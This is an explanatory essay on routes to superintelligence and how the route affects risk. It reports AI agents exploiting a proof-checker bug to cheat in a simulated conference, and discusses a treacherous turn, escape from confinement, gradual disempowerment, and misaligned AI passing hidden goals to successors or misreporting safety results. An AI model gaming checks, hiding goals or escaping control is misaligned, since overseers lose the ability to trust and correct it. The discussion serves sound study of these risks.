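Some people hope that a brain–computer interface would combine human judgement with a computer's memory and speed. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* notes that Bostrom thought this route unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and his book gives several reasons.

Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, patients with Parkinson's disease who received deep brain implants later did worse on tests of verbal fluency and memory than patients without implants. People with a severe disability may accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit. Bostrom also expected enhancement to be harder than therapy. An implant that helps a deaf person hear replaces a known signal, but nobody knows what signal would make someone better at physics.

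His main argument is that healthy people already have good connections to computers. The retina sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. Reading a screen is slow because the brain takes time to understand what it reads, so a faster connection would help little unless the rest of the brain sped up too. A device that could do most of the brain's thinking would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and would work just as well outside the skull.

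This argument is weaker for information going the other way, because people speak and type at only some tens of bits a second at best. Implants have made real progress here. In 2023, a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost clear speech to motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through an implant by trying to speak, with about a quarter of the words wrong. That is about ten bits a second, at roughly ten bits a word. The implant made a great difference to her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Even an implant ten times as fast as speech would mainly help people give instructions to AI, which would still do the superhuman part of the work.

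### Feedback among human minds

Emulations could drive a self-improvement loop in two ways. Their operators could run as many copies of the best researchers as they could afford, so the emulated workforce would grow with the supply of chips, as the AI workforce does in the models of the software loop. The emulated researchers could also find cheaper ways to run emulations.

The second way could bring an enormous gain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to include more detail than necessary, because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. If a laboratory started with the intermediate model, at 10^22 operations a second, and then learned that simple spiking neurons were enough, it could run 10,000 emulations on the computers that used to run one. Scientists could also experiment on the emulation. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital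 agents over biological agents*, Bostrom gives the example of adding neurons to one area of the cortex to see what happens, which would be very hard to do in a living brain.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such gains would keep leading to further gains. In 1998 he accepted that people would probably copy themselves into software within a century, and that easy modifications would then bring spurts of growth. But people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and a student's later years add less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Better computers made chip engineers far more productive, but chips also became harder to design, so Moore's law continued at about the same pace. Hanson concluded that a single jump in intelligence should produce a single jump in output, with no reason to expect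 faster growth afterwards.

The saving from simpler neurons fits Hanson's description well, since a laboratory can make that discovery only once. But his examples show only that some loops are weak. A laboratory that halves the cost of an emulation can immediately run twice as many researchers, whereas a student who learns faster doesn't create more students. The next saving may be harder to find, though. Hanson himself thought copying would remove the biological limit on how fast a workforce can grow. His objection therefore applies more to making each mind smarter than to making more minds.

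A later list of his doubts, which Muehlhauser quotes on his blog, includes the claim that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. If that is right, a few hundred genetically enhanced children would add little to the millions of people who already do research. Copies of one brilliant physicist would also share blind spots, as copies of one AI model do.

For enhanced people, the generation time is a bigger problem than diminishing returns. A laboratory could run fifty rounds of iterated embryo selection in 25 years, but the method itself improves only when enhanced people grow up and work on it, which takes about 25 years each time. Forethought estimates that AI companies need about three months to train a new leading model. At that rate, they could train a hundred successive models before the first enhanced child was ready to help design the next generation.

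### Can these routes keep up with AI?

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and it now looks likely to. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Even if that AI arrives twenty years later than forecast, a child born from an embryo selected today would only just be starting a research career. Emulation could also easily take longer than that.

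AI could shorten some of the wait, as it already has in brain mapping, where the slowest step used to be people correcting the mistakes of tracing software. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have reduced the most important kinds of error at least tenfold, which brings proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. If the same holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall from over $7 billion to around half a billion. AI might also learn to infer how a synapse behaves from how it looks, and a large AI workforce could easily outnumber the few hundred people in the field.

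Emulation would benefit most from AI's help because scanning a dead brain can be sped up. With enough money, a laboratory could divide the slices among thousands of microscopes. AI can't make children grow up faster, however, or shorten a ten-year test of an implant's safety. It could improve genetic scores, but only with data on large numbers of people.

An AI workforce able to solve human brain emulation could probably also improve AI, which doesn't require scanning brains under microscopes. Such a workforce would therefore probably produce machine superintelligence before emulations. Emulation could come first if AI progress stalled for decades or governments held it back for that long.

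### Would human motives make a superintelligence safer?

Training gives an AI system its motives, and developers can't yet be sure what those motives are. An emulation would start with the motives of a particular person, perhaps someone others had known and trusted for decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during a critical period.

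Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish imitating a person from emulating one, which supports this hope. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. A faithful emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't, because it reproduces the processes that made her write the diary. The same should apply to values. A system that has only learned to sound kind may stop being kind in an unfamiliar situation, while an emulation of a kind person would react for that person's own reasons.

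Human motives are not reliably safe. Tyrants have done great harm with them, without being able to run a million copies of themselves or think a thousand times faster than their opponents. No one has seen how a decent person would behave with that much power. Institutions that restrain powerful people also rely on human limits, such as the need for other people's cooperation, but an emulated ruler could staff a government with copies of himself.

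The motives might not stay the same either. Emulation is more feasible because engineers wouldn't need to understand the brain, but without that understanding they might not notice an error that damaged empathy and left memory and speech intact. An emulation might find its simulated surroundings confining, as Sandberg and Bostrom warn, and years of that could change anyone. Its operator could also edit it, or keep only the copies that worked hardest and objected least. After many rounds of editing or selection, the emulation might have little in common with the person who agreed to the scan.

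In a 2012 reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson argues that their worries about AI depend little on how artificial our descendants are. He says that values have always drifted between generations, and that faster change means people live to see more of the drift. He meant this partly as a reason to see AI as less of a special case, but it also implies that emulations running at a thousand times human speed could drift a long way from us within a few years. The starting point still matters, because an emulation starts out more or less caring about other people, whereas an AI system may never have done so.

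Human origins thus provide a better starting point but little protection afterwards. The protection is greatest for enhanced people, who would grow up in families, live under the same laws as everyone else and be impossible to copy. Society would also have decades to notice a problem. Selection for intelligence might still change other traits by accident, so the case for the safety of enhanced people depends more on how slowly the change would happen than on their having good motives.

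Research on emulation could also lead to AI that is less human than an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list brain-inspired AI among the uses of partial results. Engineers might learn enough about the cortex to build a powerful learning system long before they could copy a whole person, and that system would not have any particular person's values. In a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom calls this neuromorphic path undesirable because it could succeed without anyone fully understanding what they had built.

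## Do several routes make superintelligence more likely?

Having several routes makes superintelligence more likely, but how much more depends on whether they would all fail for the same reasons. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's book as arguing that because there are many possible routes, we can be more confident of getting there eventually. If he is right, showing that AI can't improve itself would rule out only one route. A commenter on the reading guide objected that there aren't many routes, since only AI and emulated brains could go far beyond the intelligence that exists now. The commenter also argued that the routes aren't independent.

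### Adding up the chances

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) applies similar reasoning to AI disasters. Critics can fairly object that any one detailed scenario is improbable, because every detail has to come true. The objection is much weaker if any of several scenarios would be enough. The claim that at least one of them will happen is a disjunction, and *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable part.

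Suppose that each of four routes has a 30 per cent chance of producing superintelligence by some date. These numbers are purely illustrative.

- If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 76 per cent.
- Suppose instead that all four need the same condition, which has a 50 per cent chance of holding, and that each route then has a 60 per cent chance. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49 per cent.
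- If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30 per cent, the same as for a single route.

Dependence also affects what happens when one route drops out. A government might ban it, or engineers might try it and fail.

| Relation between the routes | At least one succeeds | If a government bans one | If one is tried and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 66% | 66% |
| All need one shared condition | 49% | 47% | 27% |
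| Succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% | 0% |

When several routes depend on the same condition, banning one of them hardly changes the overall chance of superintelligence, as long as the ban doesn't affect the condition itself. The failure of a route lowers that chance much more, because it may mean that the condition doesn't hold, in which case the other routes will fail too. Pointing to other routes is therefore a good answer only to doubts that are specific to one route. If brain emulation fails because microscopes are too slow, AI is unaffected. But if self-improvement fails because nobody can tell whether a superhuman system has improved, most other AI routes face the same problem.

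Counting routes is also misleading when their chances are very unequal. If one route has a 60 per cent chance and three others have 2 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 62 per cent, even if all four are independent. The number of routes also depends partly on who writes the list. The DeepMind report divides artificial intelligence into three routes, but that doesn't make it more likely to work.

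Superintelligence needs some shared conditions and at least one working route. A comment on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* points out that we don't have to choose between saying it needs any one of several things and saying it needs all of them, because anyone can rewrite a complicated yes-or-no claim in either form.

### What the routes have in common

Genewein and colleagues list potential bottlenecks for the AI routes. The table extends their list to the human ones.

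| Condition | Routes that need it most | Routes that need it least |
|---|---|---|
| Political permission | All | None |
| Chips and energy | Scaling, large groups of AI systems, brain emulation | Genetic enhancement |
| Large investment | Scaling, chip factories, brain emulation | New methods, software self-improvement |
| Ways to evaluate superhuman work | Self-improvement, scaling, groups of AI systems | Brain emulation and genetic enhancement, at first |
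| Today's kind of AI being good enough | Scaling, groups of current models | New methods, brain emulation, genetic enhancement |
| More training data | Scaling | New methods that learn from less data |
| Slow physical experiments | Better chips, brain emulation, genetic enhancement | Software self-improvement |

Political permission is the only condition that every route clearly shares, since a government could in principle forbid any of them. Some routes depend on money more than others. Genewein and colleagues think the cost of progress could become a major bottleneck if AI improves only through scaling, but a marginal one if most of the progress comes from better algorithms.

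Evaluation may be the most important technical condition that the AI routes share. A system under enough pressure to score well will find flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

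A larger model or a larger group would not solve this problem by itself, and might find more bugs. Developers could use AI to write new tests, or judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. But feedback from scientific progress is slow and rare, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability far above the human level.

These conditions are mostly matters of degree. A chip shortage would delay scaling more than it would delay work on new methods, so the routes are neither independent nor certain to fail together. They are also more closely linked over short periods: a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could hold back every AI route for five years, but would be less likely to hold them all back for fifty. The number of routes therefore gives more support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive than to a forecast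 for 2030.

### How progress on one route affects the others

Progress on one route also helps the others. For example, training enough people to make up for the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research would take years. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Scaling would then have supplied the labour for self-improvement. Those researchers might find a new method that makes each chip more useful and allows larger groups of AI systems.

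Emulation research could lead to brain-inspired AI. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected this to happen before anyone made even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Many of the routes on his list probably lead to machine superintelligence, whichever succeeds first.

When one route stalls, researchers may put more effort into another. Genewein and colleagues expect them to work harder on new methods if scaling reaches a ceiling. This would make it more likely that at least one route succeeds than if the routes were independent. If two independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent. If the failure of one raises the other's chance to 40 per cent, the total is 58 per cent.

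The history of AI gives this idea some support. Chalmers observed in 2010 that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. He doubted that programmers would write a human-level AI directly, but did not rule out machine learning or artificial evolution. Doubts about hand-written AI turned out to be correct, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from them that AI had no future.

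If one route stalls, far more people and money are now available to move to another. According to *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* from If Anyone Builds It, private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams. But much of that money depends on current methods continuing to pay off, so if scaling stalled, investors might leave rather than fund something untested. A gradual slowdown seems more likely to send effort to other routes, while a financial crash could hurt all of them.

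### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on any particular way of building AI. It has three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow, within decades.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow, again within decades.

Each of the three premises assumes that no disaster, shortage or decision to stop gets in the way. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only 51 per cent. The argument therefore needs every premise to come true, though there may be more than one way for each to do so.

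Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The other is that evolution created human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build it much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, so our existence is weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Octopuses are better evidence, because they evolved intelligence separately and we would be here even if they hadn't. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers made emulation his main argument that human-level AI can be built. Progress in AI has since given people a more direct reason to accept this premise. In 2010, Chalmers thought it would be surprising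 if human-level AI arrived within three decades.

The step beyond human level depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If the first human-level AI came from a method that wasn't extendible, Chalmers expects it would help people find one that was. Emulated scientists on fast computers, for example, could work on machine learning.

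The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied that no method can be extended without limit. But as Chalmers points out, the method only has to work for the short distance from human level to somewhat above it, and more intelligent systems could then find other methods. A better objection today is the abstraction barrier, a possible limit on AI that learns from human ideas. AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against such a limit, at least in mathematics.

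The last premise is the hardest to defend, because it depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing their successors. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher parodied the argument with a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers. The superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and there is a limit to how much a human brain can learn.

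AI is different because its designers can change the system that does the learning as well as the lessons. But the parody shows that being good at producing successors isn't enough for an explosion if there is little room for improvement.

Chalmers also argues that if improvements in design run out, speed and numbers alone could produce something close to superintelligence, such as a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. This depends on how well extra researchers work together, which two people debate under *Rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argues that a company hiring more engineers has to settle for worse ones, while copies of an excellent AI engineer would all be equally good. The other accepts that the first few copies would add proportionally to output, but expects diminishing returns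 after that. Experiments with large groups of agents favour the second view so far.

The last premise could also be true without the proportionality thesis, if people kept scaling AI or finding new methods themselves. Having several routes makes the premise more likely, because a weak self-improvement loop would remove only one way of getting from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

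Some critics think the whole discussion rests on a mistake about intelligence. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that intelligence is a mix of many abilities in different proportions, not a single quantity that can keep rising. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call squirrels superhuman. Kelly sees no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, each better than us at some things and worse at others.

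*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that Bostrom switches between several meanings of "intelligence". Skill at prediction and planning, for example, is not what IQ tests measure and is only one of many human abilities. Evidence that AI is improving in one sense may therefore not show that it is improving in another.

Superintelligence, as DeepMind defines it, doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, though these critics are right that there may not be one. To check whether a system qualifies, we could compare it with large groups of human experts, one field at a time, in fields such as medicine, engineering and law. If it outperforms them in virtually all fields, we don't need to combine the results into one number. Similarly, we don't need a single scale to say that an adult is better than a toddler at nearly everything we would test them on.

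Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialists. Trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, but a large hospital can be better than a village clinic at every kind of treatment because it has more of everything. Kelly notes that machines as a class outdo people physically, though no single machine does. Machines as a class could also come to outdo people at thinking, and DeepMind's definition allows a superintelligence to consist of many parts. The strong version of Kelly's claim looks less plausible after 2026, when Claude, a general-purpose model, supplied key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

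The objection has more force against an intelligence explosion. An AI might get better and better at programming without getting wiser or better at settling disputes. Chalmers accepts that we can't assume abilities will rise together, but he replies that a system that lacks an ability might still be good at building another system that has it. His reply is strongest for abilities with a clear test of success, so the evaluation problem comes up again.

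Kelly also asks why the maximum possible intelligence shouldn't be close to our own. Nobody can prove that it isn't, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the limit. Brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither restriction. Superintelligence is also possible if intelligence has a limit, as long as that limit is far enough above the best human organisations.

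### Limits on any superintelligence

However it arrives, a superintelligence would not be able to do or know everything. Genewein and colleagues discuss several kinds of limit:

- Physics. Nothing can send information faster than light, and there are also limits on how fast matter can compute and how much information fits in a given space. A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. To a mind running a million times as fast as ours, that would feel like more than 18 hours.
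- Time. Some experiments can't be hurried. A superintelligence might design a drug against ageing in an afternoon, but would still have to wait years to see whether people who took it lived longer.
- Building. Moving and assembling matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make.
- Information. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and in a system such as the weather, tiny errors soon grow large.
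- Computation. Some problems would take any computer far too long to solve exactly. Playing provably perfect chess appears to be one of them.
- Logic. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. Simulations can replace some experiments, but he points out that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check that the omission doesn't matter. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would solve every problem overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence itself, because human scientists also have to wait for their experiments.

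We can infer little from the theoretical limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice. Chess programs beat every human player without playing perfectly, and a good approximation is enough for most purposes. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find it and run it. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't think anyone can say today whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

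Some apparent limits may not be real. Many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a software-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Mathematicians have proved the limits on what programs can decide, so those will stand, but many of the supposed limits on what computers can do quickly remain unproven.

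## Does the danger depend on how superintelligence arrives?

The main argument that superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't depend on how anyone builds it. If a system is far more capable than people, has goals incompatible with theirs, and can stop them from correcting it, it is a threat whether it took six months or thirty years to develop. But some hazards arise only if superintelligence comes quickly, or only if AI builds its own successors. The route also affects how likely people are to lose control.

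### An argument with no route in it

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the standard version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a more pessimistic one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Both versions need roughly the same five premises. The last column of the table follows Peter Wildeford's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, reproduces in *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

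| Premise | Support in Bostrom | Support in Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves | Several routes lead there | Machines have advantages in speed and memory, and chess and Go programs did not stop at the human level |
| 2. Its goals will not reliably be compatible with theirs | The orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Developers grow AI through training and can't specify what it ends up wanting |
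| 3. Power will help it achieve almost any goal | The instrumental convergence thesis: survival and resources are useful for most purposes | The same, and people are both competitors for resources and able to switch it off |
| 4. It will be able to take control | A large enough lead brings a decisive strategic advantage | It will be better than people at predicting and steering the world |
| 5. People will not be able to correct it afterwards | The treacherous turn: a system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win | The first failure would be fatal, so nobody could learn from it |

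The second premise is probably the most disputed. The orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant system could have terrible goals, which doesn't make such goals likely. Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that they are likely with an argument about training. Developers reward a model for its behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get high ratings will act alike until the most helpful answer is unwelcome.

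Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine in *More Was Possible*, thinks the evidence from current models is more encouraging than this. She notes that companies train their models on human writing, which is full of human values. The models' failures have also had understandable causes. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. Companies have also made openly hostile behaviour very rare, but she agrees that the methods they used may not work on much more capable systems. The good behaviour of today's models is therefore a reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but a much weaker reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe.

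Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, illustrated the fourth premise decades earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. While they thought for one minute, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan, and would eventually come up with helpful advice that also set the prisoner free. The prisoner needs only speed to escape, and the source of that speed makes no difference.

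None of these premises requires an intelligence explosion, though one would make some of them easier to believe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a similar argument and treats an explosion as just one possible way for badly motivated AI to gain control.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, they write that AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. They think it fairly likely that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed. In their view, whether this happens affects how soon people must act, but not what happens if people fail to act.

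Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that smooth progress can have abrupt effects. A nuclear chain reaction depends on how many further neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is 0.99, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out after a thousand rounds, but if it is 1.01, they will have become about 21 million. Similarly, a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, so these comparisons are a better argument for preparing early than for any particular forecast.

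A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible* points out that even Sable, the AI in the book's disaster story, considers making itself more intelligent but decides to wait, because it doesn't yet know how to make sure a smarter version would share its goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that real systems could have the same reason for caution. He worries that focusing on unimportant paths to catastrophe could lead people to overlook the most important ones. But an AI's caution offers little protection as long as companies decide when to train the next model, since they can go ahead whatever the current one would prefer.

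Collier thinks the argument needs an intelligence explosion, because its fifth premise depends on a sharp break between current AI and superintelligence. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she writes, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". They can study each system, fix what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there.

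Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Past space missions are useful preparation, but they don't allow a second attempt. Similarly, people could learn a lot from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

Collier and Harms are partly talking about different things. Harms is right that there can be only one first time that people face a system able to defeat them, however slowly they get there, but Collier is right that their chances then depend on how much they have practised. If astronomers had already deflected forty smaller asteroids, most people would be more confident that they could deflect a larger, more dangerous one.

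How much the practice helps depends on whether weaker systems behave like stronger ones. The main reason to doubt that they do is the treacherous turn. A system that has no chance of winning gains nothing by trying, so a long run of well-behaved models could mean either that their goals are good or that they are not yet strong enough to win. Gradual progress is most useful if some systems misbehave before they are dangerous and people take the warning seriously. Harms thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

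### Would steady progress lead to the same place?

In a November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that people spend too much time debating whether an intelligence explosion is near. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts this as an explosion. He expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years if progress continues at its current pace. He therefore doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than what is already happening, or even that anyone could tell the two apart.

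Smith is probably right about where current trends lead, although much of the recent progress has been on work that a computer can check. It's also hard to separate steady progress from self-improvement, because AI already contributes to it. But two routes can end in the same place and still differ in how dangerous they are.

Smith also claims that slowing AI down can't help if an explosion is possible. He assumes that an explosion starts when AI reaches some threshold of ability, so halving the pace of progress would just delay it, say from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe one is achievable. He quotes Vinge, who argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. Vinge thought every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.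 Smith adds that once the explosion starts, safety researchers will be left behind immediately and the AI will decide its own goals.

This is too pessimistic, partly because it treats the explosion as a single event that can vary only in when it happens. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that how an explosion happens and is governed matters much more than when. His best guess is that once AI does all AI research, the first year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. At four times the current pace, progress that now takes a year would take three months. A rule that halved the pace during the explosion would give people six months to deal with that progress. MacAskill also gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger explosion, which Smith's description fits better.

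Extra years before the threshold could also be valuable. In Smith's example, slowing down gives safety researchers ten years to prepare instead of five. If AI will soon be choosing the goals of its successors, the goals of the system that starts the process matter a great deal, and the researchers would spend the extra time working on them. Smith's conclusion follows only if nothing they learn in those five additional years carries over past the threshold. Vinge was less fatalistic than the passage Smith quotes suggests. He thought people could not prevent the singularity but were free to set its initial conditions, and so could influence its course.

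A slowdown could also backfire. If companies paused their work on software but kept buying chips, they would have far more computing power when they resumed, and a software explosion could go further. For this reason, MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would be good, though he is unsure and has changed his mind several times. He thinks it would have been good if researchers had found algorithms as efficient as the brain's in 1956, when computers were so limited that further progress would have had to wait for better hardware. Another commenter objects that this would have started an explosion, however slow, before anyone had thought about how to control it. Whether slowing down helps depends on what people slow down and how they use the time.

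### Six months or ten years

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord lists four ways in which recursive self-improvement could be dangerous in itself. He expects it to speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety research, careful decisions within companies or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. And a company a few months ahead of another could gain such a large advantage that it takes everything.

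To see how much speed matters, suppose that AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence in either six months or ten years, and ends up with the same abilities in both cases. Suppose also that progress is steady and that the leading company trains a new model every three months.

| | Six months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| New leading models | 2, each covering half the distance | 40, each covering a fortieth |
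| Outside assessments as long as METR's at Anthropic, one after another | 2 | About 47 |
| Elections to the US Congress | At most 1 | 5 |
| Position of a rival four months behind when the leader finishes | A third of the way | 97 per cent of the way |

With only two models, people could easily go from a system that can't take over to one that can, without seeing anything in between. In the ten-year case, they would have dozens of intermediate systems to study, and could stop if one did something alarming. An outside assessor could also finish examining a model before the company replaced it with a much more capable one.

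A fast route favours a single winner because rivals have less time to catch up. A four-month lead barely matters if the transition takes ten years, but it covers most of a six-month transition. If progress accelerated, the gap would be larger still. Bostrom also thought that a fast transition made it more likely that one project would gain a decisive advantage. Harms points out that several systems could still take off at about the same time. Having several superintelligences would not necessarily be safer for people.

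AI might speed up safety research too. If automated researchers can do ten years of work on making AI more capable in six months, perhaps they can do as much work on controlling it. But companies would have to assign enough of them to the job, and would need a way to tell whether they were reporting their results honestly. Legislatures and courts would not get ten years of work done in six months. Ord's claim that capabilities would gain more is therefore plausible, though it could be false if a company put most of its automated researchers on safety.

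Speed causes problems even if AI does exactly what its owners want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five years, governments would have to deal with a decade's worth of new technology every six months. According to the report, this progress would bring hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, claims to resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds.

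The danger of corrupted successors depends less on speed than on who does the research. A misaligned AI that writes the next model's training data or designs its tests could pass its goals on to that model and train it to hide them. This could happen even over ten years if AI did most of the research. It would be much harder if people did the research themselves, even if an enormous new supply of chips let them reach superintelligence in six months.

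A slow route gives people more chances to catch such tampering, but it also gives the tampering more chances to begin. Suppose each new model has a 1 per cent chance of being the first to go wrong. The chance that one goes wrong is 2 per cent with two models and 33 per cent with forty. Now suppose one has gone wrong, and each later inspection has a 20 per cent chance of revealing it. Two inspections find the problem 36 per cent of the time, while twenty find it 99 per cent of the time. The benefit of going slowly depends on people carrying out the inspections, and on the AI not getting better at hiding faster than people get better at detecting it.

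### A danger that needs no explosion

People could also lose control without any sudden advance or any AI plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. About 60 per cent of America's GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to take some account of what they want, but it would have less reason to if most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies.

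Competition could push every institution in this direction. A company that lets AI make its investment decisions may outperform one that waits for human approval, until the cautious company changes its policy or fails. If students expect AI to do a job soon, fewer of them may train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, so a government that tries to protect human jobs would face growing pressure to stop.

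Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people have a smaller share of economic power but may be richer than ever. For example, if the economy grew twentyfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would double even though workers' share was a tenth of what it had been. In the absolute version, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

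This doesn't require superintelligence. AI that did most jobs as well as people and more cheaply might be enough. Making every AI system obey its owner wouldn't help much, because owners would still face the same competition. A fast route to superintelligence doesn't avoid the problem either, since institutions could drift away from human interests after it arrives.

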